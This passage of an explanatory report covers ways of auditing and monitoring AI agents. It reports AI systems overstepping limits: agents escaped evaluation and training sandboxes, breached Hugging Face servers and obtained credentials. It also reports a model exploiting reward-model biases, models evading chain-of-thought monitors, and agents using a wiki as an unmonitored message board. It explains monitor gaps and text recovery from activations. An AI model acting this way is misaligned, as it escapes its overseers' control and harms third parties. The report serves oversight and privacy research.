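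These experiments support using the measure to compare evaluations, but they don't show that a score of 20% means the model recognised a test 20% of the time. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA found less awareness than the model had openly expressed. The model mentioned its suspicion in only a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. If 20 tokens in 4,000 carry a signal, a random sample of 50 has only a 22% chance of including any of them. Sampling more tokens might not have helped, because even the descriptions of tokens right next to the open statement showed no sign of awareness.

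### False descriptions and the right layer

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. The share of false statements stayed roughly constant during training.

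Auditors most want statements about the model's reasoning, such as an intention to mislead a grader, but they can't check these against the text as they can statements about the text itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to suggest explanations and then test them by other means. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

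Another test of NLAs was a complete audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because its training documents stated that reward models prefer this. Auditing agents with an NLA could find the underlying cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Their features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

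The NLA started as a copy of the target, so its own weights already contained information from the documents about reward models. Some of the information in its description could have come from those weights instead of the activation. The description may still be useful as a lead, but this makes it weaker evidence of what the target was computing at that moment.

The choice of layer also affected what the NLA could find. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. An auditor with a record of only the later layer would have missed the connection between these biases and reward models, but one who recomputes the activations can use any layer.

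Computation is the main obstacle to wider use of NLAs. Each description takes about 500 tokens, and the verbalizer is as large as the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, a length that would require generating about 5 million tokens. Describing 50 tokens from each of 1,000 saved cases means generating 25 million tokens, while describing all of Goodfire's 3 billion tokens would mean generating 1.5 trillion. Each model also needs its own trained NLA, and the main training stage for Gemma 3 27B took 36 hours on 16 H100 processors. NLAs are therefore practical for a few cases that other monitors have selected, but not for live traffic.

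### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI has built a complete chain of monitors for misconduct by its own models. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) lists four layers, followed by a human response.

| Layer | What it examines | What goes further |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Activation probes | Patterns in the model's activations | Everything flagged, plus a random 5% of the rest |
| 1: Model-based reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Suspicious activity |
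| 2: Investigative agent | The agent's full history | Cases that may need intervention |
| 3: Automated investigation | For sensitive work, the transcript together with network logs and other measurements | Alerts to people |

According to Diario TI, the reviewer gets the same context the agent had when it acted. That should make it easier to judge whether the agent could have known an action was forbidden. But an agent on a long task periodically replaces its earlier work with a summary, so that context may leave out how the task began. The investigative agent can read the earlier transcripts, reconstruct the order of events, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.

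OpenAI uses one kind of investigator to look for security incidents that somebody may have to stop, such as an escape from a test environment, and another to look for behaviour worth studying, such as deception. Separating them seems sensible, because a misleading progress report may be important for research but not need an urgent response.

How much OpenAI monitors depends on the model. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training in which the model learns from rewards). It also monitors all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. For models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, it monitors most workloads, as The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* also reports.

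However, NDTV Profit reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer because of the probes' sensitivity. This probably means that the probes would flag so much of that traffic that screening it would save little computation. These workloads get a more thorough check because the reviewer covers all of them instead of a selection, but only the reviewer and the later layers can catch misconduct in them.

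The reviewer checks these workloads at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. An agent can do a lot of damage within a single long turn, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

### The Hugging Face replay

OpenAI tested the system on the July 2026 incident that had exposed the need for it. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw in a software package server to reach the internet, then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in that evaluation.

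OpenAI later ran its current monitors on the recorded activity. They would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff could have stopped the activity in time.

The replay supports that claim only in part. OpenAI expanded its monitors after the incident and knew what had happened, so the replay did not test them on an unfamiliar attack. The company has published no independent validation of the replay. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but they studied the agents' behavior, and their report came out two months before OpenAI announced the replay result. Press accounts of the replay also give no false-positive rate, and an alert within 30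 minutes is much less impressive if the same monitors flag many harmless evaluations.

A recording also cannot show how people would have responded to an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. More alerts would not have fixed this failure to respond.

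Public reports don't establish whether probes ran in the replay. Diario TI and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* attribute the alert to the system as a whole. The reported exemption covers training runs and Codex traffic, but the incident happened in an evaluation, so probes could have been part of the test. However, the reviewer needs only the text, while probes need activations, which OpenAI would have had to save or recompute by running the original model on the transcripts. The replay therefore can't count as evidence for probes unless OpenAI reports which layer raised the alert.

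### The September detection

A live case two months later is better evidence for the system. During a training run in September, a model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the service that translates web addresses into IP addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to The Tribune, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

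In this case the monitors caught a real incident, and somebody responded quickly. But the incident happened in a reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI reportedly exempts such runs from the probes. If that exemption already existed in September, the probes played no part in the detection. One success also isn't enough to estimate recall, the share of incidents the monitors catch.

OpenAI could measure how well its probes work by running them silently on the exempt traffic, where the reviewer examines everything, and counting how many confirmed cases they would have flagged. For the rest of the traffic, it could use the random 5% to estimate how many cases the probes miss. Even a rough estimate, reported with its uncertainty, would be more informative than another replay.

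### Why text alone may become less reliable

The reviewer and the investigative agent depend partly on the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which could become weaker evidence. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also shows more signs of evaluation awareness.

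When a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence, its activations become more valuable as a second source, but the probes don't become more accurate. Evaluation awareness could also distort tests of the probes. If a model recognises that a temptation to lie is staged, its activations may differ from those in a real case, so a probe's recall in the test may not carry over to real cases.

The direction of such errors is hard to predict. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a tester wants. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable evaluations, though one might expect them to behave better in tests. The evaluations still helped to rank models, since those with better scores also tended to behave better in real use.

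Training a model to stop triggering a monitor can teach it to hide its intent, as OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found for chains of thought. Monitors also can't flag activity they don't cover, and outside reviewers have found such gaps. For example, they found that OpenAI agents had used a programmers' wiki as a message board, which no automated monitor caught, according to The Next Web.

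## Can an outside auditor trust the record, and what does it expose?

An auditor who holds a 32-byte code for each batch of entries can detect almost any later change to a record. Checking that the record was originally complete is much harder, because the auditor needs a traffic count that the developer does not control. The record also creates a privacy problem, since researchers have recovered users' text from full activations and even from the on/off states of 100 neurons.

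The developer normally decides which layers, requests and scores to keep, runs the software that saves them, and stores the result. If the log for one afternoon contains no alarms, that could mean that nothing happened, that the monitor was off, that an overloaded server dropped entries, or that somebody deleted them. Alarms can go unrecorded without any dishonesty, as happened with the disabled alarm log on Anthropic's contractor traffic.

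### Making later changes visible

At the end of each hour, for example, the developer can send the auditor a cryptographic hash of that hour's entries, called a commitment. The hash doesn't reveal the entries, but when the developer later hands them over, the auditor can hash them again and check whether the two hashes match.

A plain hash does not hide a predictable entry, though. Anyone who suspects that an entry reads "no alarm" can hash those words and compare the two hashes. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it, and reveals the salt only when revealing the entry.

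Hashing the whole hour as one block would also force the auditor to obtain every entry just to check one. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left, which goes to the auditor. To check one entry among a million, the auditor needs that entry, its salt and 20 other hashes (640 bytes), because 20 rounds of pairing reduce a million hashes to one.

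Chaining the batches makes deletions visible, because each code depends on the one before:

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁, n, bₙ)

Here H is the hash function, n is the batch number and bₙ is the hash of batch n. If the developer deletes batch 3 of 5, nobody can recompute c₃, so nobody can recompute c₄ or c₅ either. The developer could build a new chain without that batch, but its last code would differ from the c₅ that the auditor already holds.

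The protection starts only when the auditor receives the hash. With hourly hashes, a developer that discovers an embarrassing request 20 minutes into the hour has 40 minutes to leave it out of the record. A false entry also gets a valid hash.

### Telling a quiet period from a gap

A heartbeat is an entry that a monitor writes at fixed intervals even if nothing has happened. It should give the monitor's version, its thresholds, and the numbers of requests scored and dropped. The auditor can compare those two numbers with a separate count of incoming requests, for example from the gateway that receives them.

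| Ten minutes from | Requests at the gateway | Scored | Dropped | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 10:10 | 1,500 | 1,340 | 160 | 0 |
| 10:20 | 1,100 | no heartbeat | no heartbeat | 1,100 |
| 10:30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the counts, the auditor can see that the monitor wasn't reporting at 10:20 and had no work at 10:30. A log of alarms alone could look empty at both times. An overload at 10:10 left a gap of known size.

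A developer that runs both counters could falsify both. Falsifying the counts for customer traffic is risky, because they also have to match customers' bills. Internal traffic has no such outside check, and the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during internal evaluations. A server connected to neither counter would not appear in the table.

### Choosing the sample after the hashes

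The developer should commit to the whole record before learning which entries the auditor wants, so that it can't alter those entries first. Each side can commit to a secret random number, then both reveal their numbers and the sum determines the sample, so neither side controls the choice. This also stops an auditor from looking up a particular customer under the pretext of a random check.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a full inspection system based on this order of events. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The system is meant for an agreement between rival states that each suspect the other of cheating and spying, which is a harder case than a company audit.

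According to Cankaya's figures, if 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass a check, an auditor can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false. That many checks would reveal a provider who routinely substitutes a smaller model. But if only 100 records in a million are false, 3,000 checks have a 26% chance of including one.

Cankaya argues that sampling can still deter a cheater who has to stay hidden, as long as the chance of detection times the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. At a 26% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be about four times the expected gain. This reasoning applies to governments and companies, which can weigh penalties in advance, but not to accidents or to model misconduct that the developer hasn't noticed.

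### The MIRI design

In Cankaya's design, the "prover" operates the AI servers and the "verifier" wants evidence of what the servers did. The verifier installs network taps, devices that copy traffic, on the links between a group of servers and the outside world. The taps hash the traffic without interpreting it, and only the hashes leave the building. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the prover the same hashes, and the prover recomputes them to check that the taps send nothing else. The taps don't add timestamps, because the last digits could carry hidden data. Each side records the arrival times itself.

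The prover keeps the original traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which request. Later, the verifier chooses hashes at random, and the prover must load the matching data into an isolated evaluation environment inside its own data centre. This environment contains at least three separately built sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party.

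Each set checks the data against the hashes, reruns the model under the recorded conditions, and screens the content for forbidden uses. The computers release a result only if they all agree. If they find no problem, the result can be just a list of the hashes they checked, so the verifier never sees a conversation.

The rerun needs fast processors that neither side can fully inspect. In Cankaya's solution, a simple, trusted device sends the inputs to the fast processor but withholds the prover's claimed answer. Even a compromised processor then has no answer to copy, so it can pass only by doing the calculation.

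If the prover can't produce the data, or the data don't match the hash, the prover fails the check. A rerun with a different result is harder to interpret, because the prover may have lied about the model or the conditions, or there may have been a technical fault. Cankaya warns that treating every fault as cheating would soon destroy an agreement, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on how to investigate. If the three sets of computers produce different results, they release nothing and the mismatch leads to an investigation.

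The taps also help the verifier check that the record is complete, because they observe everything that crosses the monitored links, regardless of what the prover's software records. The verifier would notice if the hashes suddenly stopped. The taps cannot observe communication outside those links, so the design also relies on guards, inspections and measures against hidden radio or power-line signals.

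Cankaya expects the input and output tokens to be enough for most purposes and suggests fingerprints of activations as extra evidence to distinguish runs that produced the same text. The fingerprints would be stronger evidence if the verifier supplied fresh random numbers for them during the run, because the prover could not then compute the fingerprints in advance. An auditor looking for deception could presumably load a probe into the evaluation environment and apply it to the recomputed activations.

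### Which parts exist

Nobody has built the complete system, and its parts are at very different stages.

| Part | Status according to Cankaya |
|---|---|
| Network taps and traffic recorders | In commercial use; the Frankfurt stock exchange used 60 devices |
| Exact rerun on a different processor | Proof of concept, not yet optimised for speed |
| AI inspector that reads evidence and returns a verdict | Demonstrations; resistance to manipulation is an open problem |
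| Device that removes hidden signals from network traffic | Research prototype on a programmable switch; no hard-wired version |
| Cross-checks between mutually distrusted taps | Published design that still needs engineering tests |
| Timing test that distinguishes one server's memory from another's | Not demonstrated |

A prover may also be unable to account for all the traffic that leaves its servers, much of which has nothing to do with running models. Cankaya aims for the equipment to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%.

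Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace the evaluation environment. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 processor to prove a pass of 2,048 tokens through a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 3,000 checks would take one A100 about 28 days, which a large developer could afford. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't reproduce the rounding of the original run.

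An auditor working with a cooperative company could do without most of this hardware. Hash chains, heartbeats and drop counts need only ordinary software and very little storage, so a developer that wants outsiders to rely on its logs has little reason to leave them out. The evaluation environment is also worth imitating, because it lets an auditor check private data without taking a copy.

### Recovering text from activations

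Activations are no safer to share than the conversation itself, even though they look like meaningless numbers. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states, and presents a method that recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states of one layer. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) concludes that the last-layer hidden states of GPT-2, a small older model, are as sensitive as the original text.

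Recording only which neurons are active can still expose prompts and answers. Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, recovered both from the on/off states of 100 neurons in a model's first layer, less than 0.03% of the neurons in its feed-forward layers. The recovered text scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of how closely two texts match, where 1 is a perfect match.

The result is less surprising given how little information it takes to identify a token. Kimi K2 Thinking's vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens, so 18 yes-or-no values are enough to give each token its own code. A hundred neurons supply 100 such values, though many carry overlapping information.

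Jo and colleagues attacked a service that ran on ordinary processors and saved time by skipping inactive neurons. They assumed the attacker had the base model's weights. When the service used a privately adapted version, they needed 400 neurons instead of 100. An outsider who steals activations from a closed model without having its weights would have a harder task. But the developer's staff have the weights, as does anyone who has downloaded an open model, and an auditor who reruns requests needs access to them too.

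Less detailed records reveal less. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, recovered natural-text inputs of up to 17 tokens from the output scores of models with up to 3 billion parameters. Nazir and Finlayson (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities from several steps of the answer and in one case recovered 60% of hidden prompts exactly, up from 17% with earlier methods. That increase is a reason for caution about any record that seems safe today, because methods for reading it can improve after it is stored.

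### What each kind of record discloses

A record's size is a poor indicator of how sensitive it is. A 1,000-token conversation takes 4 KB as text and 14 MB as one layer's activations, but both disclose the same conversation. The table's entries for features and fingerprints are inferred from the results above, not measured.

| Record of 1,000 tokens | Size | What a reader with the model's weights could learn |
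|---|---|---|
| Full vectors, one layer | 14 MB | The text |
| 64 features per token | 192 KB | Probably most of the text |
| TOPLOC fingerprint | about 8 KB | Whether a guessed text is correct, and possibly more |
| Salted hash of the request | 32 bytes | Nothing, without the salt |
| One score for the request | 2 bytes | The monitor's judgement of the request |

A list of 64 features chosen from 65,536 can encode over 700 yes-or-no values per token, far more than the 100 that Jo and colleagues used. Features for similar words may overlap, which would make recovering the exact text harder. But the list poses a privacy risk even if no text is recovered, because a curious employee could search it for conversations about topics such as illness or sex.

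An intruder can use a fingerprint for its intended purpose, which is to check whether a text matches it. This could confirm, for example, that an employee had pasted a known confidential document into a chatbot. Keeping the seed of a random-projection fingerprint secret makes this check much harder. Fingerprints that each cover many tokens should also reveal less than separate fingerprints for each token, though this needs testing.

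A single score doesn't reveal a request's wording, but it can still harm the person who made the request. When misuse is rare, most people flagged by a weapons probe have done nothing wrong, and a file that links their names to the flags puts them under suspicion. Totals can also expose private information, as the cancer predictions from RouteScan's expert counts showed.

### Protecting the record and keeping it useful

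A developer should protect stored activations at least as well as the conversations they came from. Encryption helps if a thief copies the disks, but it does not stop the people who hold the key from reading the record. The developer and an outside body could each hold half of the key, so neither could read the record alone. This would slow urgent investigations, so automatic monitors would still need to read activations while the model runs.

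Encryption also doesn't fully protect data during computation. The service that Jo and colleagues attacked ran in a confidential virtual machine, an environment meant to keep a customer's data secret even from whoever runs the server. The attack worked because the server's owner could still observe which parts of memory the model used. Cankaya's decision not to depend on such environments seems justified.

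Access rules can limit what an auditor receives. Cankaya mentions a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and may answer an auditor's questions only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". An auditor who asks many questions could still piece together private information, so the number of questions also needs a limit. A language model that reads hostile text can also follow instructions hidden in it.

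Deleting records quickly is the surest way to prevent their theft, but it would have destroyed the evidence of the incidents that Anthropic found months later. As a reasonable compromise, the developer would keep full vectors only for flagged cases under investigation and encrypted text for several months, because an auditor can recompute everything else from the text. Hashes, heartbeats and daily totals contain little personal information, so the developer could keep them for years.

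Deletion also interferes with checking the commitments, because a conversation that the developer deleted on schedule will look like a failed check if the auditor later asks for it. The two sides therefore need to agree on deletion dates in advance, and the developer should log each deletion. Once the text and its salt are gone, the remaining hash proves only that an entry once existed.

### What EU law requires

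The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement among the areas covered. A general chatbot or coding agent is not subject to this requirement merely because it runs on a powerful model. The requirement probably wouldn't cover a developer's own tests before release either, and several of the 2026 incidents happened during such tests.

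According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system once it is in use. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, the logs must record at least the start and end time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

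Article 19 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

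None of these duties applies yet. The European Union amended the Act on 8 July 2026, setting new dates but leaving the text of all three articles unchanged.

| High-risk systems | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components and regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly after it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. The Commission can limit how Articles 12 and 19 apply to some products if other EU law gives equivalent protection.

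The three articles don't mention activations and don't appear to require a provider to record them. A provider could probably comply with a log of times, inputs, outputs and errors. An alarm from a probe might count as an event relevant to identifying a risk, in which case the provider would have to keep the alarm but not the activations behind it. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26, which could settle the point. The articles also don't mention hash chains, heartbeats or drop counts, so a log could satisfy them and still leave an auditor unable to tell a day with no events from a day whose records are missing.

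For systems that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, supervises directly, the amendment does let the office order a company to provide access and to retain all data the office considers necessary for checking compliance. Such an order could plausibly cover stored activations, or the old weights an auditor would need for a rerun. It would come too late for anything the company had already discarded.
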